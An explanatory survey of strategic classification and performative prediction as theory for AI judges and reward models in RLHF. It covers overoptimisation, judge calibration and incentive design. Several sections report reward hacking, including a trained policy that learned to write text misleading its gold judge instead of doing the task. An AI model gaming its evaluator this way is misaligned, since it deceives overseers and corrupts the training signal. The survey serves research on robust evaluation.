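# Strategic classification and performative prediction as theory for AI judges used in training

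## What a judge's guarantee covers and what training does to it

Strategic classification and performative prediction are two branches of machine-learning theory about predictors that change the data they have to predict. For example, when a bank publishes its lending rule, some applicants will soon rearrange their finances to satisfy it. Strategic classification models those applicants as agents who alter their inputs to pass a classifier. Performative prediction is more general and assumes only that deploying a predictor shifts the distribution of the data. The same situation arises in AI training when one model grades another's work and developers adjust the graded model until its grades go up.

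An AI judge is a model that scores or accepts another model's outputs in place of a human. Developers use judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and because many tasks, such as writing a consoling reply or a short story, have no answer key for a program to check against. Some judges are language models that read an output and write a verdict, while others return only a number. A judge whose scores are used to train another model is called a reward model, and the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output, and training changes those probabilities.

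### From scores to a training signal

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. In a common variant, AI judges replace the human annotators. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the language model then trains towards one model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's blind spots.

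The last step is a loop in which the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. An output's quality affects the update only through the judge's score. In the experiments reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote eight outputs per prompt and the judge scored them from 0 to 9. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. So an output with a score of 8 becomes more likely if its group averages 6, and less likely if its group averages 8.5.

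Most implementations add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under the trained policy and their probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and large if the policy now favours outputs that the reference model almost never produced. Training maximises the judge's score minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A later section gives the formula for the resulting policy.

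### How a judge earns a guarantee

The owner of an AI judge would like to guarantee a specific rate of agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to do this for judges that compare two answers and pick the one that people would prefer. The same statistics apply to a judge that accepts or rejects single outputs.

The method uses a calibration set of cases with human verdicts (500 in the main experiments). For each case the judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and it abstains if the confidence is below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the method starts at 0.999, where the judge decides very few cases, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the humans on those cases. In a small sample the observed error rate can be too low by chance, so the method replaces it with an upper confidence bound computed from the binomial distribution.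 It then lowers λ step by step and stops at the last value before the bound exceeds α, the error rate the user will tolerate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then agrees with humans on at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it decides. Here α is the tolerated error rate, and δ bounds the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produced a threshold that is too lenient.

The proof holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but a poor one lowers coverage, meaning that the judge abstains more often. Jung and colleagues found that language models overestimate how often they agree with people, so they prompted the judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts to imitate, and averaged the answers to estimate confidence. When a cheap judge abstains, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. On a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%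 agreement and δ at 10%, a cascade of three judges decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 judged every case and agreed with the humans only about 78% of the time.

The binomial bound works only if the calibration cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues state this assumption, and they also strained it by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The 85% target was still met in 91.0% of runs, though coverage fell to 55.4%. This is reassuring about using a judge on unfamiliar chatbots, but it is weak evidence about training, since nobody had optimised those chatbots to score well with this judge.

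### The same judge after training

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs of a policy. The judge accepts 600 of them, and people reject 30 of those 600, an error rate of 5% among accepted outputs. With δ at 10%, the binomial upper bound on this error rate is about 6.3%. Developers then train the policy on the judge's verdicts. After training, 200 of every 1,000 outputs are of a kind that the judge always accepts and people always reject. Among the other 800, the judge's acceptance rate and error rate are the same as before.

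| | Outputs | Accepted by the judge | Accepted, but people reject them | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| After training, old kind | 800 | 480 | 24 | 5% |
| After training, new kind | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| After training, all | 1,000 | 680 | 224 | 33% |

The judge is the same model with the same threshold, and its error on the old kind of output is still 5%. Only the mixture of outputs has changed. The run looks like progress if measured by the judge's acceptance rate, which has risen from 60% to 68%, but the number of accepted outputs that people also approve of has fallen from 570 to 456.

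The guarantee can fail with fewer than 200 bad outputs. If the new kind makes up 5% of outputs, the error is about 13%, and a 1% share is enough to raise it above 6.3%.

A more careful calibration probably wouldn't have caught this. Suppose that the untrained policy produced the bad kind of output once in 10,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 would then contain no example of it about nine times in ten, and a sample that did contain one would add only a single error to the count. That is correct for the untrained policy, since a flaw so rare hardly affects the error rate. But training makes the flaw common because the judge always accepts it.

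The KL penalty may not prevent this either. A policy that raises the frequency of the bad kind of output from one in 10,000 to one in five, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence of only about 1.3 nats from the original policy, well within the range that experiments on the subject explore.

The example is deliberately extreme, since the judge is wrong about every output of the new kind. Real flaws are usually less clear-cut, but the mechanism works as long as the judge scores some kind of output much too highly and training can find it.

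### Overoptimisation

This is called overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher judge score still means higher true quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the judge's score on new prompts as well as old ones, but a higher score no longer means its responses are closer to what people wanted. He thinks RLHF "can never fully solve" this problem because the reward is itself a learned model.

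The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of outputs that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised against the smaller models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one to which the smaller model gives the highest score.

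Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL distance and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL distance of about 6), then tested it at n = 60,000 (about 10).

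Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs that leave the distribution the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. The same-distribution condition that the calibrated judge relied on fails here too, for the same reason. Independent, well-behaved noise in the judge's score would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Selecting harder on the score would then partly select for noise, so the policy's true quality would rise by less than its score, but it would still rise.

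The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

More human labels push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may travel. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the policy can't legitimately gain any more from the labels. By this formula, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000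 raises the ceiling on the gain by about 25%.

Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted shape closely and rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward models the data can't distinguish √log M from log M, but this matters little here because both grow slowly. A large model was again used in place of people, and the experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled outputs without training a policy.

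Liu and colleagues did train policies, and their study is the most direct evidence on AI judges as a training signal. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. On a fixed test set, the best ordinary judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 88 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is excellent by the usual standard, yet every policy trained on one of these ordinary judges ended in severe overoptimisation, with most earning the top score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Giving the judge a task-specific marking scheme raised its agreement to nearly 90, but the policies still overoptimised in the same way.

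When the researchers read the outputs of a policy trained on a judge that reasons in writing before it scores, they found that the policy had learned to produce text that misled the gold judge instead of doing the task. Such judges had at first seemed better because policies trained on them also earned high marks from the gold judge. The same trick also worked on a different judge on a public benchmark. Gao and colleagues had assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, but a model with 8 billion parameters has now done so, at least in effect. This also weakens the experimental design, since a gold score can stand in for human opinion only if the gold judge isn't fooled too.

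Agreement scores on a fixed set of test outputs did not show how differently two of the reasoning judges would perform in training. The judge that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.94, and the one that had not scored 85.99. Policies trained with the first judge received higher scores from the gold judge, though not necessarily because their outputs were better, while the scores of policies trained with the second fell.

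Collecting fresh human labels on the trained policy's outputs and resetting the threshold restores the guarantee for the current policy. But if training continues, the policy will adapt to the new threshold as it did to the old one, and the new labels will also go out of date. Strategic classification and performative prediction both start from the question of what can be guaranteed about a judge's errors when the outputs it will evaluate depend on the judge itself.

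## Strategic classification: agents who change their inputs to pass

The number of books in a pupil's home correlates strongly with success at school, so a school could use it to decide whom to admit. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with this example and models the problem as a game between the owner of a classifier and the people it classifies.

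### The game

Each agent in a population has features x. A true rule h labels every agent as deserving to pass (+1) or not (−1), and a cost function c(x, x') gives the price of changing one's features from x to x'. The game has three steps:

1. The owner publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each possible set of features.
2. Each agent sees f and picks the features x' that maximise f(x') − c(x, x').
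3. The classifier labels the new features. The owner's payoff is the share of agents for whom f(x') equals h(x).

The x' that an agent picks in the second step is its best response. An agent that f already accepts keeps its features. A rejected agent finds the lowest-cost features that f accepts and adopts them if the cost is less than the value of passing. If the cost is higher, the agent keeps its original features, since a change that doesn't lead to acceptance gains nothing. The value of passing is 2 when the labels are −1 and +1, but the scale is arbitrary, and the example below sets it to 1.

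The third step compares the verdict with h(x), the label of the agent's original features, so moving never changes the correct label and every move is gaming by assumption. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys a separate branch of the field, covered in the next section, in which some changes make the agent better qualified.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one party (the leader) commits to a choice and the other (the follower) responds to it. The owner leads, and can therefore choose f by working out how agents would respond to each candidate. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy that any classifier achieves after agents respond, and Hardt and colleagues measure their algorithms against it.

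### An example with numbers

Suppose quality x is uniform on [0, 1] and an agent deserves to pass if x is at least 0.5. Passing adds 1 to the agent's payoff, and moving subtracts 5 per unit. An agent will move up by at most 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

If the owner publishes a threshold of 0.5, which would make no errors if nobody moved, every agent between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5 and passes. These agents are 20% of the total and 29% of those who pass. A threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, because agents between 0.5 and 0.7 move up to 0.7, while for those below 0.5 passing isn't worth the larger move. A threshold t passes everyone who started above t − 0.2, so the error rate is |t − 0.7| for any t between 0.2 and 1.

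With the threshold at 0.7, deserving agents between 0.5 and 0.7 have to change their inputs to pass, although they should pass without doing so. The change costs them 0.5 on average, and it costs an agent just above 0.5 almost the full value of passing. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls such costs the social burden, which a later section discusses. The total cost of moves is the same with the threshold at 0.5, but there the undeserving agents bear it.

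The example also shows why the owner has to commit to a threshold. After the agents who started between 0.5 and 0.7 move to exactly 0.7, no agents are left between those two values, so a threshold of 0.6 looks just as good as 0.7 on this data. But if the owner switched to 0.6, the next agents would move up from as low as 0.4, and 10% of all agents would pass without deserving to.

### Which costs make the problem solvable

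With one feature and a known cost, finding the right threshold is simple arithmetic. Hardt and colleagues asked when an owner can do something similar with many features and only a sample of labelled agents. They found an efficient method for separable costs, which have the form c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the cost of having certain features however the agent got them. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs as much as buying 50 books. The definition also requires that every agent have some option that costs nothing.

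Under a separable cost, the accepted point with the lowest c₂ is the target with the lowest cost from every starting position. Who passes depends only on that point, so the owner can replace any classifier with a threshold on c₂ and the same agents will pass.

Only the threshold is left to choose. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm works out which labelled examples would end up passing, and it keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. Given enough examples, its accuracy is very likely to come within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum, even if h is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn in the ordinary setting.

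The strategic maximum may be low, however. If only thresholds on cost matter, the owner can tell deserving agents from undeserving agents only to the extent that the deserving start out with features that are costly to acquire. If books were free, a school that looked only at books could do no better than admit everyone or no one.

Agents may also have several ways to change their features, each with its own separable cost, and use whichever has the lowest cost. With k such costs, the owner sets k thresholds and accepts only features that clear all of them. The same guarantee holds, but the running time grows exponentially with k. Any cost function on a finite population can be expressed this way if k is large enough, but k may have to be as large as the square of the population size.

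Hardt and colleagues proved that approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard for general costs, even if the owner knows every agent's true label and the cost is an ordinary distance. This means no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof only rules out approximations whose error shrinks as the population grows, so a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, 1% of the maximum may still exist.

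They also tested their method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. Half of the posts were spam. They assumed that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link or a phone number but loses almost nothing by changing the number of words. They then simulated the spammers' moves with different costs from those they had given the algorithm. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers did only a little gaming.

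*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports a reproduction of this experiment. A classifier that did not account for gaming was 81% accurate before the agents changed their inputs and about 54% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that anticipated the changes brought accuracy back to about 80% across a range of cost settings. Both experiments used a formula to simulate how spammers respond, so they show how much correctly predicting the response can help, but not whether real spammers respond this way.

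### When the costs are unknown

Podimata notes that most of the literature assumes the owner knows the agents' costs. In the uniform example, a moderate mistake about the cost does moderate harm. An owner who believes that moving costs 5 per unit publishes a threshold of 0.7. If moving actually costs 4 per unit, agents can move up by 0.25, and 5% of all agents pass without deserving to.

The harm can be much worse if agents cluster near the boundary. Suppose half start at 0.49 and don't deserve to pass, and the other half start at 0.51 and do. At a cost of 5 per unit, a threshold of 0.7 still separates the two groups perfectly. At 4.5 per unit, it is worthwhile for everyone to reach 0.7, so everyone passes and the classifier is right only half the time.

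Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this kind of collapse is possible for a broad class of cost functions. They consider an owner who deploys only once and so can't learn from mistakes. They propose listing the plausible costs and choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across them. In the uniform example, if the cost could be anything from 4 to 10 per unit, this rule gives a threshold of 0.675 and an error of at most 7.5%.

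An owner who can deploy many classifiers can instead learn from how agents respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies an owner who never sees agents' original features or costs, which may vary between agents. In each round the owner publishes a vector of weights w, which gives features x the score w·x. An agent then submits features, and the owner learns the agent's true label. Only undeserving agents are strategic in this model, on the grounds that spammers try to get around a spam filter and ordinary senders don't. A strategic agent maximises its score minus the cost of changing its features, so it values a higher score even if it already passes.

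The main result is that the owner can learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed classifier, for a wide family of costs. The gap between them is called Stackelberg regret. It is the owner's total loss minus the total loss the best single classifier in hindsight would have had, given how agents would have responded to that classifier.

The costs have to be convex and grow faster than linearly with distance, as squared distance does. The owner's loss is then a convex function of w, so a step-by-step search can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. For instance, if changing a single feature costs (a/2)(x' − x)², an agent moves by w/a and gains w²/a in score. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the score inflation from gaming. If the cost is proportional to distance, there may be no best response, because an agent who profits from the first unit of movement profits equally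 from every further one. The uniform example avoids this problem because passing has a fixed value.

If a fixed share of agents is strategic, regret after n agents grows at most in proportion to n^(3/4), compared with √n if no agents are strategic. Cutting the average regret per agent to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many agents instead of 100 times. Learning is slower because the features agents submit depend on the published weights w. The owner sees the loss at those weights but can't calculate what slightly different weights would have produced, so has to vary them at random to find out.

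### When agents arrive one by one

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) also has agents arrive one at a time, but it uses a graph to describe gaming. Each node is a possible set of features, and a line between two nodes means that an agent at one can move to the other. Δ is the largest number of neighbours any node has. The owner has a finite list of candidate rules and, in the basic version, one of them would classify every agent correctly after the agents move.

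Without gaming, the owner can classify each agent by a majority vote of the remaining rules and, after each mistake, discard the rules that voted wrongly. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so an owner who starts with 1,000 rules makes at most nine mistakes.

With gaming, this method can fail in every round. For example, suppose a central node has ten neighbours, and ten rules each accept a different neighbour and nothing else. A deserving agent arrives at the centre. Any one of the rules would classify it correctly, because the agent would move to the neighbour that rule accepts. But each neighbour gets only one vote out of ten, so the majority rejects every node, and the agent stays put and fails. The owner has made a mistake but can't discard any rule, so the mistakes never end if the same kind of agent keeps arriving.

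The solution is to accept any features that at least one in Δ + 2 of the remaining rules accepts. Ahmadi and colleagues show that every mistake then removes at least that fraction of the remaining rules, which limits the total to (Δ + 2) ln |H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 rules and Δ = 10, that is at most 82 mistakes. They also show that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, so this lower bound rises with the number of ways to game.

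An owner can also draw the classifier at random in each round. Ahmadi and colleagues found that this works better when agents see the drawn classifier before they respond. The owner can then make the average regret per round shrink towards zero, whereas regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if agents know only the probabilities. The methods that achieve shrinking average regret occasionally publish a classifier that accepts everyone. Agents have no reason to change their features in such a round, so the owner sees their true features and can check how every candidate classifier would have done.

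*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improved the guarantee to a regret of order √(T log |H|) over T rounds, even if none of the candidate rules is perfect. No better rate is possible even without gaming. To reach it in general, the owner has to publish some classifiers that are not on the list of candidates. When one of the rules is perfect, randomness helps less, and in the worst case the number of mistakes in a long run still grows in proportion to Δ.

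All these bounds require some knowledge of the graph. Ahmadi and colleagues allow the graph to have extra lines, but this makes Δ larger. According to earlier work that Hutton and colleagues cite, if the owner doesn't know the graph at all, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, so a thousand rules could lead to on the order of a thousand mistakes.

### From applicants to outputs

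The table restates the game in terms of AI training. In the rows marked "loose", the two sides differ in ways that could matter. A later section examines these differences.

| Strategic classification | Training against a judge | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Judge | Close |
| Owner, who commits first | Developer, who fixes the judge before training | Loose |
| Agent, who responds | Policy | Loose |
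| Original features x | Outputs of the reference model | Loose |
| Changed features x' | Outputs of the trained policy | Close |
| Cost c(x, x') | KL penalty | Loose |
| Acceptance | Judge's score | Close for accept-or-reject judges, loose for graded scores |
| What the agent deserves, h(x) | True quality of the output | Loose |
| Best response | Policy at the end of training | Loose |

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same translation. The leader is whoever provides the reward model, and the follower is a language model that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty. (Some other papers make the policy the leader.) In the paper's example, a model initially answers a political prompt with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at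 2. With β = 1, using these values as rewards raises the share of neutral responses to only 23%, because the penalty keeps the model close to its initial behaviour. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

The leader does better here by publishing values other than the true ones, just as the owner in the uniform example did better with a threshold of 0.7 than with the true standard of 0.5. If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best reward model is a threshold that gives the maximum to every response whose value to the user exceeds a certain level and nothing to those below it. But this calculation relies on the leader's estimate of each response's value being correct. If the leader overrates some responses, as overoptimised judges do, exaggerating the rewards for those responses makes the outcome worse.

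### Strategic agents and adversaries

Strategic agents differ from the adversaries in the literature on adversarial examples, who alter inputs to make a classifier err. A strategic agent wants to be accepted, which is the right answer if the agent is deserving. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They give the example of a good student getting into a good college, which benefits both sides.

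In the uniform example, suppose an adversary can shift any agent by up to 0.2 in either direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the adversary can make undeserving agents above 0.3 pass and deserving agents below 0.7 fail, so 40% of the verdicts are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops all the wrongful passes, but the adversary can then make every deserving agent below 0.9 fail, so the error rate is still 40%. No threshold does better against this adversary, whereas a threshold of 0.7 makes no errors against strategic agents who can move by up to 0.2.

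Preparing for the worst case can be wasteful if the other side has aims of its own. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) makes this argument for image classifiers and similar systems, where training against adversarial examples tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It proposes replacing the adversary with a set of strategic opponents whose possible aims the designer specifies.

Training against a judge is closer to the strategic case, since it never rewards a good output for failing. It therefore encourages only one kind of judge error, accepting bad outputs. A tester who writes outputs to expose the judge's mistakes is an adversary, and will look for both good outputs that the judge rejects and bad ones that it accepts.

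## Gaming the judge and real improvement

In the basic game, moving never changes an agent's correct label. This assumption suits a spam filter but not a judge used for training, because developers train the policy to make its outputs better. The correct verdict on a trained policy's output depends on that output, not on what the policy would have written before training.

Real improvement changes which judge is best. In the uniform example, the owner raised the threshold from the true standard of 0.5 to 0.7 to keep out undeserving agents, who could move up by as much as 0.2. Suppose instead that moving up raises an agent's true quality by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.5, the agents who started between 0.3 and 0.5 deserve to pass once they have moved, so the threshold makes no errors and the share of deserving agents rises from 50% to 70%. An owner who mistakes this improvement for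 gaming would set the threshold at 0.7, in which case nobody below 0.5 moves and the share stays at 50%.

### Changing a cause and changing a sign

Paying off debt and opening more credit cards might both raise a borrower's credit score, but only paying off debt makes the borrower more creditworthy. Podimata calls features like debt causal and features like the number of credit cards proxies. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines this distinction using a graph of the features and the true quality Y, with arrows from causes to effects. It treats an agent's move as an intervention, which sets some features to new values and lets everything downstream respond. An intervention can change Y only if it changes a cause of Y.

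The paper's running example is a software company that favours applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good engineers tend to contribute more but contributing doesn't make them better, the extra contributions are gaming. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

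The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = (average Y after agents respond to f) − (average Y before).

Miller and colleagues say that f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. I(f) is an average, so it can be positive even if some agents got worse. Oddly, a classifier that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, because its I(f) is 0. Miller and colleagues also define the same quantity for agents with particular features, which is more useful for the hard cases below.

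Rewarding a non-causal feature can lead agents to improve their quality, so a judge need not ignore every such feature. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature x raises quality, quality raises a sign z, and the classifier's score is z alone. Agents can change x and z directly, and the effort needed to change one depends on what they do to the other. Suppose raising both together takes less effort than raising z alone. With one choice of effort function, an agent's best response is to raise z by 1.25 and x by 0.5, so quality goes up by 0.5 even though the score doesn't use x. If the interaction runs the other way, so that raising z takes less effort when x falls, the agent lowers x by 0.5 and quality drops by the same amount.

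A judge can safely reward a sign of quality if faking the sign is harder than earning it. For instance, a judge might favour maths answers that include a worked check. This encourages correct answers as long as getting the answer right is the easiest way to write a convincing check.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also argue that designing a classifier that rewards improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. The argument assumes that the graph has no loops, that the designer knows which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point, and that agents at least roughly best-respond. It then goes as follows:

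1. Changing a feature can raise quality only if the feature is a cause of quality, directly or through other variables.
2. If one variable directly causes another, some change to the first raises the average of the second.
3. Suppose a procedure could take any data and any costs, and either return a classifier that incentivises improvement or correctly report that none exists.
4. Take two connected variables, A and B. Tell the procedure that B is the quality to improve, that changing A is free, and that changing anything else is prohibitively expensive. By the first two premises, it will return a classifier if A causes B and report failure if B causes A.
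5. One such query for each connected pair reveals the direction of every arrow. Observational data generally can't reveal this, so no such procedure can work from observational data alone.

The second premise is the most open to doubt. Miller and colleagues prove it for a broad family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. They also give an exception. If Y equals x multiplied by a random factor that averages zero, x affects Y in nearly every individual case, but no fixed change to x raises Y on average.

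They describe these as "not hardness results per se", since a designer can still do the causal work. The theorem also concerns a procedure that has to succeed for every choice of quality and cost. Someone building one judge needs to know only what affects the quality of one kind of output. Experiments can help with that, and text is unusually easy to experiment on. A developer can pad 200 answers, leave another 200 alone, and ask people to rate them all. The difficulty is making an edit that changes only one thing.

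The same problem arises with costs. Some earlier work, including *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, assumes that a change costs more the more it raises quality, and costs nothing if it doesn't raise it. Miller and colleagues show that anyone who could construct such a cost function from data would again have worked out the causal graph.

### Effort that the judge can't see

The difference between causes and signs matters for training because the policy can work on either, and the judge sees only the resulting text. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model this choice as an agent dividing a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features at a known rate, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and the agent chooses the mix of actions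 that gives the highest score.

Suppose an hour of fact-checking adds 1 unit to a correctness feature with weight 0.5, and an hour of padding adds 4 units to a length feature with weight 0.2. Fact-checking adds 0.5 points per hour to the score and padding adds 0.8, so an agent with ten hours spends them all on padding and scores 8 points without checking any facts. The agent switches to fact-checking only when the weight on length falls below 0.125, because at that weight an hour of padding also adds 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 points.

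The weight of 0.2 may be right for the original data. If careful writers also tend to write at length, longer answers are better on average, and a developer who fits the weights to human ratings will give length a substantial weight. That fit finds the weight that predicts best given how length and quality go together before anyone responds to the judge. It can't determine which weight is safe, because that depends on how easy it is to produce longer answers, and the ratings contain no information about that.

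The switch at 0.125 is abrupt because returns are constant. If each feature instead grows with the square root of the units put into it, the agent splits its time, spending 39% on padding at a length weight of 0.2 and 20% at 0.125. Any positive weight on length then leads to some padding.

Setting the weight on length to zero would solve the problem here, but sometimes no choice of weights works. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 unit to both the test mark and the homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. The student can replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes left over. So no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will make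 the student study.

If an hour of study adds 2 units to each of the test and homework marks, matching those gains by cheating and copying takes 80 minutes, so there is a grading scheme that gets the student to study. With constant returns, the student studies if the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. Cheating is still the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying is still the fastest way to raise the homework mark, but studying raises both at once.

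Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this replacement test determines in general whether a scoring rule can induce the desired effort. If other actions can match every feature that the desired effort produces, using less effort in total, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce it. Otherwise a weighted sum of the features can, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. A developer whose judge fails the test has to give it new evidence, such as the result of running the code or looking up the citations.

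Scoring several criteria at once can also backfire. Suppose one judge scores accuracy and another scores clarity. An hour of fact-checking adds 3 units to the accuracy score, an hour of rewriting adds 3 to the clarity score, and an hour of superficial polish adds 2 to both. The numbers are the same as in the classroom example, but here the superficial effort is what raises both scores.

| | Points per hour, one criterion only | Points per hour, average of both |
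|---|---|---|
| Classroom: studying | 2 | 2 |
| Classroom: cheating or copying | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two judges: fact-checking or rewriting | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two judges: superficial polish | 2 | 2 |

Each judge alone would encourage one kind of real work, but their average encourages polish. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same numbers in one of their proofs and show more generally that averaging two good rules can produce a bad one. Adding criteria to a judge therefore helps if real work raises scores on several of them together, and hurts if an easy trick does.

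The model assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge. It also assumes that all agents are alike and optimise perfectly. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open the case where the output must be accept or reject. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) addresses that case for linear classifiers on a causal graph. It describes which classifiers lead agents to the desired effort, but finds that computing one can be difficult, even when agents know the classifier and the graph.

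### Judging by causes alone

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a classifier does if it uses only causal features. In its model, each agent has a feature that causes the outcome, a spurious feature that doesn't, and a hidden factor that influences both the outcome and the spurious feature. For a loan applicant, these might be income, education and family background. Rejected agents change their features if the change needed to pass is within their budget, and the outcome then changes if they have changed the causal feature.

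In one of their examples, the causal feature is uniform between −1 and 1. Half the agents have a hidden advantage and deserve to pass from −0.5 upwards, while the rest deserve to pass only from 0, so the causal feature alone doesn't determine who deserves to pass between −0.5 and 0. If nobody could change their feature, a threshold of 0 would wrongly reject 12.5% of all agents. But if agents can raise it by up to 0.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0 moves up to 0, where everyone deserves to pass, and the error falls to zero.

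The linear classifier that is most accurate before agents respond to it also uses the spurious feature. After they respond, 16% of them pass without deserving to.

Góis and colleagues prove that a strict classifier based only on causal features makes no errors once agents' budgets are large enough for them to leave the ambiguous region. With small budgets, using the spurious feature can reduce errors. In the example, a linear classifier that uses it does better at budgets from 0.2 to about a third, because too few agents can reach the threshold by improving.

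A second result applies when outcomes are partly random and classifiers are trained only on data from before agents respond. The loss of the best causal classifier stays below a fixed bound however the agents respond, but no such bound exists for a classifier that uses every feature. In simulations, the causal classifier did much better when the spurious feature was easy to change, and slightly worse when the causal feature was the easy one to change.

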